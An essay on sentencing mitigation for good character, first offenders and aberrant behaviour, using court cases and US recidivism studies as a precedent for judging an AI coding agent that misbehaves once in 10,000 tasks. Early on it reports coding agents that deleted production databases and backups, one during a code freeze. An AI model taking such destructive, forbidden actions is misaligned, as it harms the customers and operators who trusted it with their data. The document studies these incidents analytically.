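# Out-of-character acts and first offenders in sentencing, as a precedent for judging AI models

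## One bad act against a good record: the question and the basic ideas

Judges in many countries have long given a lighter sentence to a person whose crime does not fit an otherwise good record. Mitigation means lowering a sentence because of facts about the offence or the offender, and the discount is the reduction for a mismatch between the act and the record. The rules are changing. New South Wales abolished mitigation for good character in June 2026. In November 2025, the US Sentencing Commission removed the federal guideline on "aberrant behavior", roughly a brief and unplanned crime in a law-abiding life, but only because it was simplifying its guidelines by removing nearly all the listed grounds for departing from its sentencing ranges. American judges can still weigh the same facts. The discount remains the most developed precedent for the newer problem of how to judge an AI model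 that behaves well nearly all the time and once does something seriously bad.

Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. A bank clerk works for twenty years without a conviction or a complaint, then takes money from a customer's account. A coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a company's computers with little supervision, has completed 10,000 recorded tasks. In one, it deleted a customer's data. The logs of the other 9,999 show no similar act.

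The agent's case is invented, but it closely resembles real incidents. On April 24, 2026, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours and lists reservations and customer records among the losses. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The invented case adds a record of 9,999 tasks that went fine.

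### What a court would ask about the clerk

Australian courts assess good character in two steps, which the High Court set out in *Ryan v R* (2001). The judge first disregards the theft and decides whether the clerk is otherwise of good character. If she is, the judge must take that into account in sentencing, but its weight depends on the circumstances.

Most of the argument happens at the second step. The NSW Sentencing Council, in *Good character at sentencing* (2025), collected the features that have led courts in New South Wales to give good character less weight. Courts ask whether the offence was an isolated act, whether the offender planned it carefully, whether it abused a position of trust, and how serious it was. The clerk's theft was isolated, which helps her. We don't yet know how much she planned it. She may have spent a month preparing a false withdrawal slip, or she may have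 seen an unattended account and taken a chance. The abuse of trust counts against her, since theft in the course of employment is one of the Council's own examples. So even a person who steals once in twenty years is not a clear case for leniency.

Prosecutors raise these same points. In *2017 SGHC 133* (2017), a breach-of-trust case that reached the Singapore High Court, a woman had taken money to satisfy a guarantee she had given to a lender. The prosecution accepted the facts she put forward in mitigation but argued that they carried little weight, because she had carried out a series of transactions that needed meticulous planning, not a "one-off". The reduction in sentence at stake in such arguments can be small. In the New Zealand High Court's *2025 NZHC 3730* (2025), a first offender convicted of theft by a person in a special relationship complained on appeal that the sentencing judge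 had allowed a reduction of only five per cent for her previous good character.

A court would also consider whether the clerk pleaded guilty, paid the money back and showed remorse. These are separate grounds for mitigation because they concern what she did after the theft, and the discount is for her record over the twenty years before it.

### Mitigation and the different kinds of good record

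Courts have long considered an offender's good character. In eighteenth-century England, many felonies, including property crimes, carried a mandatory death penalty, and judges softened the law by recommending pardons. According to the NSW Sentencing Council, judges often cited good character in those recommendations, and it helped a prisoner greatly if neighbours would call him honest and industrious or an employer would take him back. In 1908 the English Court of Criminal Appeal released a first-time burglar whose last employer had come to court ready to rehire him. The clerk's lawyer would look for similar witnesses today.

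Three terms tend to blur together in this area, and the difference matters later:

- A first offender is a person who comes up for sentence with no previous convictions; some systems also require no earlier arrests.
- A clean record is the absence of recorded convictions, which does not prove that no offences occurred.
- Good character is a favourable finding about a person, which a court draws from a clean record, reputation or good works.

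A person can have one of these without another. In a dissent quoted in the National Judicial College of Australia's sentencing guide, Justice Kirby of the High Court of Australia observed that a first offender may or may not have a good character and may simply "have been lucky in not having been apprehended before". Conversely, under the Sentencing Council's *M2 Good character*, part of the guidance for courts in England and Wales, evidence of charitable work may reduce a sentence whether or not the offender has previous convictions. The clerk is a first offender with a clean record, but the court still has to decide whether she is of good character.

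### Blame and risk

A good record might bear on a person's culpability, meaning how much blame they deserve for an act, and, separately, on how likely they are to do it again.

Courts use an offender's record both to predict reoffending and to judge blame, often together. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *No previous convictions or no relevant/recent convictions* gives as its first reason for a lighter sentence that first offenders re-offend at significantly lower rates than repeat offenders. It adds that they are "normally regarded as less blameworthy" than people who have committed the same crime several times. Justice McHugh similarly said in *Ryan* that good character may suggest that the crime was out of character and that the offender is unlikely to repeat it, and that a morally good person may deserve less punishment than a morally neutral or bad one for an identical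 offence.

Blame and the risk of reoffending can change independently. Suppose the bank dismisses the clerk and no other bank will ever hire her. She is then very unlikely to steal from another customer's account, but she deserves as much blame for the theft as she did before. Now suppose instead that she stole because a lender was threatening her son. Many people would blame her less, even though she would be more likely to steal again if the threats continued.

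Some philosophers would not keep the questions separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a forward-looking tradition in which praise and blame are tools for shaping future conduct. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that punishment should aim only to create motives, and that retaliation for past wrongs had no place in a civilised society. On that view, the clerk's record matters only to the extent that it helps predict what a punishment would achieve. R. Jay Wallace objected in 1994 that blame is an attitude directed at a particular individual for a wrong already done, which this view leaves out. Wallace's objection seems to fit the courtroom better, because judges and guidelines cite blameworthiness as a reason in its own right.

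The distinction between blame and risk matters even more for the coding agent. If its operator removes its permission to delete data, that accident becomes very hard to repeat, but any blame for it stays the same. It is also unclear whether the agent was to blame at all. It caused the deletion, but causing something is not enough for moral responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a young child can cause an outcome without having the powers and capacities that responsibility requires. One can ask how likely a model is to delete data again without first deciding whether it can be morally responsible.

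### How a model produces a sample

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*. A sample is one output, or one course of action, produced by a series of these draws. For a coding agent, the text includes the commands it issues and the computer's responses. A single task can therefore involve thousands of draws, and an unusual one early on changes the text the model reads for every later draw.

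This is the main reason the same prompt can give different results. Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared two small models from 2024 over repeated runs of the same prompts. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory every run should produce the same text, but in practice the runs often differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

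The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the researchers made the calculation independent of the server's load, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found that it is significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Rounding will therefore rarely change the next step when the model gives one option a probability near 1.

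Differences in wording are harmless in themselves, but it matters how often the agent's draws end in a deletion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a single output shows a given behavior and the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular prompt produces the behavior when it is run once. Researchers can estimate this probability by running the prompt many times and counting how often the behavior appears. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, often below one in a hundred, even for requests the model refuses on most attempts.

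One deletion in 10,000 tasks is a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, but very different models could have that rate. One model might have the same one-in-10,000 chance of a deletion on every task. Another might have no chance of one on 9,999 tasks, while something about the remaining task made a deletion nearly certain. Running the failed task another hundred times would help to tell these cases apart, though a court cannot do the same with a human offender's act. In the first case there is a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deletion, and in the second nearly every run would end in one.

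### Versions and instances

The clerk who stole is the same person who worked honestly for twenty years. For the agent, sameness takes more care.

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the probabilities. An instance is one running conversation or task that uses those weights. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance to distinguish it from the hardware, because one conversation may pass through servers in several cities and one chip may handle many conversations at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may change the version without notice while keeping the same product name, so the 10,000 tasks in the agent's log could come from more than one version.

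Even if a single version did all the work, it ran as 10,000 separate instances, and none of them carried anything over from the others unless the operator gave them a shared memory. Someone judging the version can count 9,999 good tasks in its favor, but someone judging the instance that deleted the data has no earlier record to consider, because that task was its only one.

Beckmann and Butlin note that this bears on responsibility, because people hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. The philosopher David Chalmers gives some support for the narrower unit in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. But he is addressing who is talking, and the right unit for blame or risk could be different.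 It might also be possible to call an act "out of character" without settling on a unit. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, suggests that a model's character could be a recurring disposition to respond in a certain way, which might appear in more than one model.

### The question, and the decisions it involves

Does a rare bad sample from a usually well-behaved model deserve a discount like the one a court might give the clerk? The answer depends on several smaller decisions. A sentencing judge faces the first four, and the rest concern how to apply those four to the model.

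1. What is the clerk's record, and what does it predict about her?
2. Was the theft out of character, or was it only the first one that anybody noticed?
3. If it was out of character, why should that lower the punishment? Does she deserve less blame, or is she just less likely to steal again?
4. How large should the discount be, and when should the court refuse it?
5. What is the agent's record? This means settling which version it belongs to, which tasks it covers and how many samples are enough.
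6. Was the deletion an aberration, or was it the model's normal behavior turning up at its normal rate?
7. What should a good record change for a model, which nobody is going to send to prison?

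## Establishing a person's good record, and what it predicts

At the sentencing hearing, the clerk's lawyer can offer three kinds of evidence of her good character, which the NSW Sentencing Council classes as criminal record, general reputation and meritorious conduct. Her criminal record is blank. Her reputation is what colleagues and neighbours think of her, which they usually set out in letters to the judge. Meritorious conduct means good deeds unconnected with the crime. Courts have given credit for remarkable war service, starting a youth club and rescuing someone from danger.

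The sentencing statutes of Victoria and the Northern Territory list much the same factors. Judges may consider the number, seriousness, date and relevance of any earlier findings of guilt, the person's general reputation, and any significant contributions to the community. The New South Wales statute had only the words "the offender was a person of good character", so judges had to work out what counted.

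These are very different kinds of evidence. A judge can check a criminal record against official files. Reputation is other people's opinion, and Justice McHugh of the High Court of Australia distinguished it from character itself, which he took to be a person's inherent moral qualities. Good deeds are facts rather than opinions, but they often reflect a trait unrelated to the offence. If the clerk founded a youth club, that is evidence that she is generous with her time, but it is little evidence of how she handles other people's money.

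### From pleas for pardon to letters of reference

The mixture goes back to eighteenth-century pleas for pardon. Neighbours and employers came to the trial to persuade the court that the prisoner was innocent. If that failed, their testimony could still persuade the judge to pass a lighter sentence, where the law allowed one, or to recommend a pardon. The Crown generally followed the judge's recommendation, though murderers and forgers could rarely expect mercy.

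The historian Peter King, whom the NSW Sentencing Council quotes, studied the reports in which judges made these recommendations. A reputation for honesty and hard work helped a prisoner, and so did being described as "sober", "quiet" or "inoffensive", meaning no threat to the good order of the community. King also found that a claim to be a first offender was much more credible when former neighbours backed it up. So the witnesses who vouched for a prisoner's character often vouched for the clean record as well, which may be one reason lawyers still conflate good character with a clean record.

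Another historian, Douglas Hay, was more critical, arguing that the system let the propertied classes use the courts selectively. A gentleman could have a petty thief condemned and then earn the thief's gratitude by arranging for mercy. On his account, establishing good character depended partly on having influential people willing to speak for the defendant.

Written references came later, and by the early nineteenth century both sides in misdemeanour cases submitted sworn statements before sentence. Written petitions for pardon may have influenced this practice. Sentencing hearings became less formal late in the century, when judges turned to rehabilitation and wanted to know about the whole person. In the 1950s, lawyers in New South Wales were still citing early English appeal decisions on good character.

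### Why courts confuse a clean record with good character

In 1997 Chief Justice Gleeson of New South Wales noted that courts used "good character" ambiguously, sometimes to mean only that the offender had no previous convictions and sometimes to mean something positive, such as a history of good works. The confusion persisted in a 2025 manslaughter case that the NSW Sentencing Council describes, where the judge's remarks on good character rested entirely on the offender's lack of convictions and likelihood of reoffending. Yet the statute listed good character and each of these as separate mitigating factors, so a careless judge could count the same lack of convictions more than once.

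The rule against increasing a sentence because the offender is a bad person adds to the confusion. The rule exists because such an increase would punish the offender for crimes that are not before the court. Justice Gummow pointed out in *Ryan*, the High Court's 2001 decision on good character, that this reasoning holds only if bad character consists of criminal behavior. A court that measures bad character by convictions can easily come to treat a lack of convictions as proof of good character.

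The Council had already called that step a logical fallacy in 2008. It reasoned that a lack of convictions is generally neutral, because a lack of evidence that someone is bad isn't evidence that they are good. The criminologists Nigel Walker and Nicola Padfield, however, thought that giving credit for a clean record was "very much the same thing" as giving credit for good character, and that in both cases the court was sentencing the person's character along with the offence.

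The logical point seems right. A clean record can still have value, but someone has to show separately what it is evidence of.

### What references and records leave out

The defence chooses who writes the references. Suppose the clerk has worked with twenty people and her lawyer collects five warm letters. The judge would see the same five letters whether the other fifteen colleagues admired her or had never trusted her with the cash drawer, so the judge can learn little from them about what those fifteen think. The NSW Police Force, in its submission to the NSW Sentencing Council, called such references "fundamentally self-serving statements" and pointed out that prosecutors and courts may not have the resources to challenge them.

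The prosecution would not normally call the fifteen to say that she was greedy, either. The legal scholar Kate Warner asked why a bad reputation should not count against an offender when convictions can. She answered that courts should punish people for their crime, not for what others think of them. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule means that judges hear about reputation mostly when it is favourable.

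Even complete and sincere testimony covers only what the witnesses could see. The offender in *Ryan* was a priest who had sexually abused boys over a period of twenty years, but the sentencing judge found that his character and reputation were otherwise unblemished. Some crimes are hard to commit without a good name. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Fraud offences*, a guide for judges, notes that serious frauds usually depend on the offender's previous good character, because without it nobody would have put the offender in a position of trust. The clerk's bank presumably gave her access to customers' accounts because of her good character.

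A person with a clean record may still have offended, because a crime leads to a conviction only if somebody notices and reports it, the police bring a charge, and the prosecution proves it. Sexual abuse and domestic violence often take place in private, and many victims never report them, so a clean record is especially weak evidence that someone has not committed those offences. In a 2023 case, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal distinguished between finding that a man had no previous convictions and finding that he had never offended.

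The same court had put the point more bluntly in *R v Smith* (2000). The offender had committed a series of frauds but had no previous convictions, so formally he looked like the clerk. The court held that he stopped being a first offender as soon as he committed the second fraud, "only he had not been caught out". It compared him to a man who sexually abuses young people for years without detection. Such a man can't rely on his lack of previous convictions at sentencing, because the charges themselves explain why his record stayed empty.

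The Judicial Commission of NSW cites *Smith*, with other cases, for the rule that good character carries less weight if the offender repeated the crime over time or took steps to avoid detection. Courts have applied similar reasoning where the other crimes came afterwards. In *R v MAK* (2006), a man who had already been convicted of other offences was before the court for a sexual assault that predated them. He had no convictions when he committed the assault, but the Court of Criminal Appeal refused to treat that as mitigating.

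A clean record is the strongest evidence when an earlier offence would probably have been discovered, so the weight of the clerk's record depends a good deal on how thoroughly the bank has checked. If its auditors go back through her accounts and find thirty small thefts over the past six years, she is in the same position as Smith. If they check all twenty years and find nothing, her clean record becomes much better evidence, even though the official file hasn't changed.

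### Who counts as a first offender in the American studies

Researchers can test whether a clean record predicts good conduct. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, has published several studies that compare offenders' records with what they did after release.

The studies use the guidelines' system of criminal history points. An offender gets three points for each earlier prison sentence of more than thirteen months, two for a shorter one of at least sixty days, and one for most lesser sentences. People with zero or one point fall into the lowest of six criminal history categories. Someone with zero points may still have convictions, because the guidelines don't count some old or foreign convictions and some trivial ones, such as those for loitering or public intoxication.

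Commission staff spent more than a decade trying to define a "true" first offender. The hard question was whether to exclude people who had been arrested but never convicted. In 1989 the staff worried that arrest records were unreliable, and the guidelines already stated that an arrest alone could not justify a higher sentence. A 1991 working group proposed a two-level reduction for people with zero criminal history points who had used neither violence nor weapons, and the guidelines eventually adopted something similar. The early groups had no data on reoffending, so they could not check which definition identified the people least likely to reoffend.

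The data come from *Recidivism and the "First Offender"* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2004), which used a random sample of 6,062 US citizens sentenced in federal court in fiscal year 1992. The researchers took these people's earlier arrests and convictions from the reports prepared for sentencing, and used FBI records to follow them for their first two years back in the community. They counted a person as a recidivist if he or she had a new conviction, a new arrest whose outcome was missing from the FBI's file, or a revocation of probation or post-prison supervision.

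The researchers considered three possible groups of first offenders, all with zero points:

- Of those with no previous arrests, 6.8 per cent reoffended.
- Of those with previous arrests but no convictions, 17.2 per cent did.
- Of those whose only convictions were for the trivial offences that never earn points, 8.8 per cent did.

For comparison, the rate was 22.6 per cent among people with one point and 36.5 per cent among people with two or more.

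So people with a minor conviction reoffended less often than people who had arrests but no conviction. A judge who looked only at convictions would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round. The 8.8 per cent rate for people with a minor conviction is the least certain of these figures, since they made up only 1.5 per cent of the citizens sentenced that year. But among people with no convictions, the reoffending rate clearly rose with the number of previous arrests, from 6.8 per cent with none to 13.2 per cent with one and 23.2 per cent with two or more.

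Part of the explanation resembles *Smith*. Maxfield and colleagues looked at why the earlier arrests had not led to convictions and found that prosecutors or courts had dropped fewer than half of them. Another 26.5 per cent were still pending, and 15.7 per cent had an outstanding warrant. Some of these people lacked a conviction only because the federal court reached their latest crime before another court had dealt with an earlier one.

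Police attention could also explain part of the gap. Someone who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested both before and after the federal sentence, even if that person commits no more crime than anyone else. The researchers also reported rates based on new convictions alone, which were 2.5 per cent for people with no earlier arrests and 5.3 per cent for people with arrests but no convictions. The gap is narrower on this measure but does not disappear. This only partly answers the worry, since convictions usually begin with an arrest too.

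### The eight-year studies

The Commission later followed much larger groups for longer. *The Past Predicts the Future* (Kyckelhahn and Cooper, 2017) covers 25,431 US citizens who left federal prison or started probation in 2005. It counts any new arrest over the next eight years, including arrests for alleged violations of supervision. Police rearrested 30.2 per cent of the people with zero points and 46.9 per cent of those with one.

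No other one-point difference within a criminal history category came with so large a change in the rearrest rate. At the top of the scale, 85.7 per cent of people with fifteen or more points were rearrested.

Kyckelhahn and Cooper then divided the people with zero points by whether they had any earlier contact with the justice system, meaning an arrest or a conviction that earned no points. The rearrest rate was 25.7 per cent for those with no contact and 37.4 per cent for those with some.

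*Recidivism of Federal Offenders Released in 2010* (Cotter, Semisch and Rutter, 2021) repeated the study with 32,135 people, again over eight years. The rates for people with little or no record were all somewhat lower than in the earlier study, but their order was the same.

| Study | People followed | Follow-up | Zero points, no earlier contact | Zero points, some earlier contact | One point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
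| Maxfield and colleagues | Sentenced in fiscal 1992 | 2 years | 6.8% | about 19% | 22.6% |
| Kyckelhahn and Cooper | Released or on probation in 2005 | 8 years | 25.7% | 37.4% | 46.9% |
| Cotter and colleagues | Released or on probation in 2010 | 8 years | 20.3% | 32.7% | 42.3% |

The "about 19%" is a weighted average that covers both groups of first offenders who had earlier contact with the law. It also covers the remaining people with zero points, who had more serious convictions that the guidelines did not count.

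The reoffending rate for first offenders is nearly four times as high in the second study as in the first, but much of the difference is due to the longer follow-up. Among everyone in the 2010 group, whatever their record, 28.6 per cent had a new arrest within two years and 49.3 per cent within eight.

The researchers also counted different events. In the 2004 study, a new arrest did not count if the file showed that it had ended without a conviction, but in the later studies such arrests counted. Cotter and colleagues say they used arrests because the outcome was missing for 44.1 per cent of the charges in their records. They accept that this overstates reoffending, since the police need much less evidence to arrest someone than a court needs to convict.

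The groups also differed. The 2004 study began with people sentenced in a single year and left out the 14.7 per cent who had died, were still in prison or had not yet been out for two years. Many of those would have been serving long sentences. The later studies began with people who returned to the community in a single year, regardless of when they were sentenced.

For the clerk, the relevant comparison is across each row. In all three studies, people with no earlier contact reoffended least, people with some contact came next, and people with one point reoffended most.

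### What the rates mean for one offender

The clerk falls into the lowest-risk group if she has never been arrested. In the most recent of the three studies, police rearrested about one in five people in that group within eight years. On these figures, she is less likely to reoffend than most people being sentenced, though she still might.

Her age and the type of crime also bear on her risk. Cotter and colleagues found that 72.5 per cent of people under 21 at release had a new arrest, against 15.9 per cent of those aged 60 or over. The rate was 35.5 per cent for fraud, theft or embezzlement and 70.6 per cent for firearms offences. A clerk with twenty years at the bank is probably in her forties or older, and her crime is in the group with the lowest rate.

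These characteristics tend to go together. In the 2004 study, people with no earlier arrests were older than the other offenders and far more likely to be women. Almost half had committed fraud or theft. In the year before the crime, 20.9 per cent had used illegal drugs, compared with 45.6 per cent of people with two or more points. Some of the gap in reoffending may therefore come from age, sobriety or steady work, which tend to accompany a clean record.

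A judge who only wants to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending may not care whether her clean record, her age or her steady job explains why the risk is lower. But if the judge lowers the estimate for the clean record, and then again for her age and job, the judge has probably counted some of the same information twice.

The researchers relied on official files to learn about crimes both before and after the sentence, so more data of this kind wouldn't reveal the crimes that went undetected. A careful thief could steal before and after the sentence, keep a clean record in both periods, and count as a success in all three studies. Kyckelhahn and Cooper acknowledge that even arrest records miss many crimes, because victims don't report them or the police don't arrest anyone. The studies are strong evidence that people without a record are less likely to be caught again. That is probably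 because most of them commit fewer crimes, but the figures can't show how many are just better at hiding them.

### Whether good character predicts anything more

The clerk's lawyer will also want the judge to treat the letters and the youth club as signs that she won't steal again. Courts have often reasoned this way. In *Vartzokas v Zanker* (1989), a South Australian court said that a person with a good upbringing who lapses into crime has "the potential moral fibre" for rehabilitation. Other judges have suggested that people of good character are better able to feel the censure in a criminal penalty, and so are less likely to need a second penalty.

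The NSW Sentencing Council found no empirical evidence that good character by itself reliably predicts reoffending or rehabilitation. A royal commission on child sexual abuse had raised the same concern in 2017. In 1999, Justice McHugh had noted that psychological studies no longer supported earlier generations' confidence in character as a predictor, largely because people behave differently in different situations.

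The Council's most specific evidence is about sexual offences. Researchers associate sexual reoffending with deviant sexual interests and an antisocial or unstable way of life. The list of warning signs includes earlier offending at a young age, victims who were strangers, and dropping out of treatment. It does not include a history of good works as a sign of either higher or lower risk.

A lack of evidence that good character predicts conduct is weaker than a study that compared offenders with strong and weak references and found no difference between them. Evidence about sexual offences is also a poor guide to bank theft. The two members who dissented from the Council's recommendation, the barristers Felicity Graham and Richard Wilson SC, thought that a history of good conduct could suggest a lower risk, depending on the type and extent of the offending. They may be right about some offenders,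 but they offered no figures.

Anyone who wants to shorten a sentence because of a prediction should have some reason to believe the prediction. For predictions based on good character, that reason is mostly intuition. The majority recommended abolishing good character as a mitigating factor, and New South Wales did so in 2026.

Much of what the letters contain would still be useful under the majority's approach. The majority wanted judges to look directly at things with an established link to reoffending, such as a stable job and ties to law-abiding people. An employer's letter saying that the clerk is a fine person would no longer help her, but one saying that a job is waiting for her still could. The burglar whom the English court released in 1908 had that kind of witness.

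The majority did recommend keeping a clean record as a mitigating factor. A court can check it against official records without relying on the opinion of the offender's friends. It also has a narrow meaning, which makes it harder to apply too broadly. Most importantly, the Council cites Australian and British research in which the number of previous convictions was a powerful predictor of reoffending, and notes that corrective services use it in their risk assessments. There is less need to deter an offender who is unlikely to reoffend.

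Most of that research is about what convictions predict as they accumulate, but the clerk's case depends on having none. The American figures are more useful here because they show a large difference between people with no points and people with only one.

The majority accepted that relying on a clean record can be unfair as well as misleading. A disability service said that people with disabilities come into contact with the justice system more often, so they are more likely to have a record when they are sentenced. A victims' group argued that people with money and connections are more likely to face a charge and escape conviction. These objections suggest that two people who have behaved in much the same way can arrive in court with different records, though they do not show that the record fails to predict reoffending.

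The Council therefore wanted strict limits on what judges infer from a clean record. Judges should not conclude that the offender has never committed another crime, or use the record to reintroduce good character as a factor under a different name. The Council also asked the government to monitor what happened in practice. Judges had nearly always discussed a clean record and good character together, so nobody knew how much weight they would give a clean record on its own.

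## Deciding whether the act was out of character

A clean record shows that the clerk has no earlier recorded crimes, but every convicted person had a clean record before their first conviction. A judge needs something more to call the theft out of character, and American federal courts disagreed for a decade about what that should be.

The federal sentencing guidelines give each crime an offence level, and a table combines the level with the offender's criminal history category to produce a range in months. When the courts first argued about out-of-character acts, a judge had to sentence within the range unless there were grounds for a departure, a sentence outside the range for a reason the guidelines allow. The reason had to be something the US Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered when it wrote the guidelines.

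The Commission named one such reason in its introduction to the original guidelines. It said it had not dealt with "single acts of aberrant behavior", which might still justify probation for fairly serious crimes, but it did not define the phrase. The remark came in a passage about probation, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. Fairless* (1992). The Commission thought courts had given probation to too many people convicted of serious economic crimes, so it required at least a short period of imprisonment for many of them. A few could still get probation if their crime was aberrant behavior. The federal appeal courts, or circuits, each set the rule for the trial courts in their own region, and they disagreed about who qualified.

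### The spontaneous-act reading

The strict reading began with the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Carey* (1990). James Carey ran a trucking company in Indianapolis that had accounts at two banks. For at least fifteen months, he hid shortages in both accounts by check-kiting. Every working day his bookkeeper wrote checks on each account to cover the shortage in the other. Carey signed the checks and usually deposited them himself. By the time one of the banks noticed, the shortage had reached $219,000.

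Carey was a sympathetic defendant. He was 62, had been the pastor of a church for years and had no criminal record. By sentencing he had repaid all but about $20,000, and the appeal judges accepted that he had wanted to get his company through hard times, not to enrich himself. The guideline range was 12 to 18 months in prison. The trial judge gave him one month, partly on the view that the fraud was a single act of aberrant behavior.

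The Seventh Circuit set the sentence aside. It agreed that Carey had led a model life but held that aberrant behavior had to be more than a first offence or something "out of character". Aberrant behavior generally meant a "spontaneous and seemingly thoughtless" act, because someone who acts suddenly and without continued reflection is arguably less accountable. Carey had committed hundreds of acts and could have stopped on any working day.

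For contrast, the Seventh Circuit described *United States v. Russell*, a case from the year before. A bank had mistakenly given an armoured truck driver and his partner an extra bag containing $80,000, and they kept it. A week later they confessed, and the driver returned everything he had taken. The court thought this came much closer to aberrant behavior, although the trial judge had refused the driver a departure and sentenced him at the bottom of the range instead.

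Several other circuits followed *Carey*. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Anthony Eaton* describes the court's earlier decision about a man named Glick, who had mailed five confidential company documents on five separate days over ten weeks. The trial judge had counted this as one aberrant act because all five mailings belonged to the same criminal enterprise. The appeal court disagreed, citing Glick's extensive planning and the number of actions he took.

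The Third Circuit took the strictest view of aberrant conduct in *United States v. Marcello* (1994). David Marcello, a lawyer, had borrowed $75,000 in cash from a client to help his firm buy an office building. He knew that banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so he deposited $9,000 on each of seven successive working days. The money was legal, and prosecutors did not accuse him of evading tax. The court still refused to call his conduct aberrant, because it took some planning. It added that judges should not consider whether the defendant was a first offender.

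The court reasoned that people with no record already get a lower range through their criminal history category, so a departure for the same reason would benefit them twice. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned the same way about a robber with no criminal history points.

This is a good objection to basing a departure on the record alone, but it isn't a reason to ignore the record. A court can hardly decide whether an act was aberrant without knowing what the person normally did.

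### The totality-of-circumstances reading

Other circuits wanted judges to look at the whole case. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Takai* (1991). Akiko Magneson, who ran a tiny gem business from her home, met an immigration official on a flight from Tokyo. A few weeks later she called him about a green card for the wife of her friend Hiroyasu Takai. Over about a week of calls, which he recorded, she agreed to pay him $15,000 for green cards for three or four people.

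Takai agreed at first, then consulted a lawyer, who told him the plan was illegal. He withdrew his wife from it but still lent $1,500 to a student at his flying school who wanted to take part, and he passed two students' bribe money to Magneson. Agents arrested Magneson when she delivered the first $7,500 at a hotel.

The sentencing range for both defendants was 8 to 14 months, and they had to serve at least half the minimum in prison. The trial judge departed downward by one offence level, just enough to avoid prison. Each received four months of home detention, five years of probation and a $15,000 fine.

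The Ninth Circuit upheld the sentences. Prosecutors objected that the pair had taken many steps over several days, but the court answered that "single act" could mean the crime and not each step towards it. The conspiracy and the offer of money were so closely related that they counted as one. Prosecutors also warned that anyone who had never been caught before could call a first crime an aberration. The court agreed that a clean record was not enough, but it found other evidence. The pair had not sought money for themselves, the official had encouraged them to continue, and Takai had spent a lot of his own money helping victims of crime and an earthquake. His decision to withdraw for his own benefit while helping the students made no sense, and the court took this as a further sign of aberration.

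Judges could apply this approach broadly. In *Fairless*, a man in a ski mask robbed a bank of $10,652 with an unloaded pistol. He suffered from manic depression and had just lost his job, and his family and friends wrote that the robbery had come as a complete shock. The Ninth Circuit upheld a sentence of 30 months, though the range began at 51. In *United States v. Stanfield* (1994), the same court reversed a trial judge for treating spontaneity as the test, because even a series of actions planned in some detail could be one aberrant act. In 2000, the Tenth Circuit noted that it had upheld departures for cocaine trafficking and voluntary manslaughter.

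The First Circuit defended the broad reading most fully in *United States v. Grandmaison* (1996). Philip Grandmaison was an alderman in Nashua, New Hampshire, and the marketing director of a construction company that wanted a $6.3 million contract to renovate a school. After public questions about the conflict of interest, he left the committees that handled the project. He then secretly lobbied three colleagues and gave them dinners, money and other gifts, and the company won the contract by one vote.

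At sentencing, the defendant produced a hundred letters about his good deeds and character, and even the prosecutors recommended a departure. The trial judge said he would have liked to agree, but he imposed eighteen months because he thought the law required the act to be spontaneous. The First Circuit sent the case back. It held that judges could consider spontaneity, personal gain, good deeds and efforts to undo the harm, but that none of these was a requirement.

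The court mainly argued that counting acts would be absurd, because almost every crime involves several. Even the driver in *Russell*, the standard example of a spontaneous offender, had agreed with his partner to take the money, taken it and then kept it for a while.

That seems right, but if "single" refers to the crime in the charge, Carey's fifteen months of check-kiting could count as a single act too, because prosecutors charged it as one scheme to defraud a bank. A judge would have to exclude him on other grounds, and the broad reading gave judges a list of factors to consider but no rule for how many were enough.

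The strict courts focused on how the defendant had committed the crime, while the other courts mainly considered how the crime compared with the rest of the defendant's life. A defendant can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as Carey did.

### Amendment 603 and its conditions

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 603* (2000) was a compromise. The Commission thought the spontaneous-act rule too restrictive and the totality approach "overly broad and vague". It wrote a new guideline, section 5K2.20, which defined aberrant behavior for the first time. A judge had to find four things:

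1. The defendant committed a single criminal occurrence or a single criminal transaction. The Commission meant this to be somewhat broader than a single act, so a theft with several steps could qualify.
2. The crime involved no significant planning. A little planning was therefore acceptable, unlike under *Marcello*.
3. It was of limited duration. The guideline set no maximum number of hours or days.
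4. It was a marked deviation from an otherwise law-abiding life.

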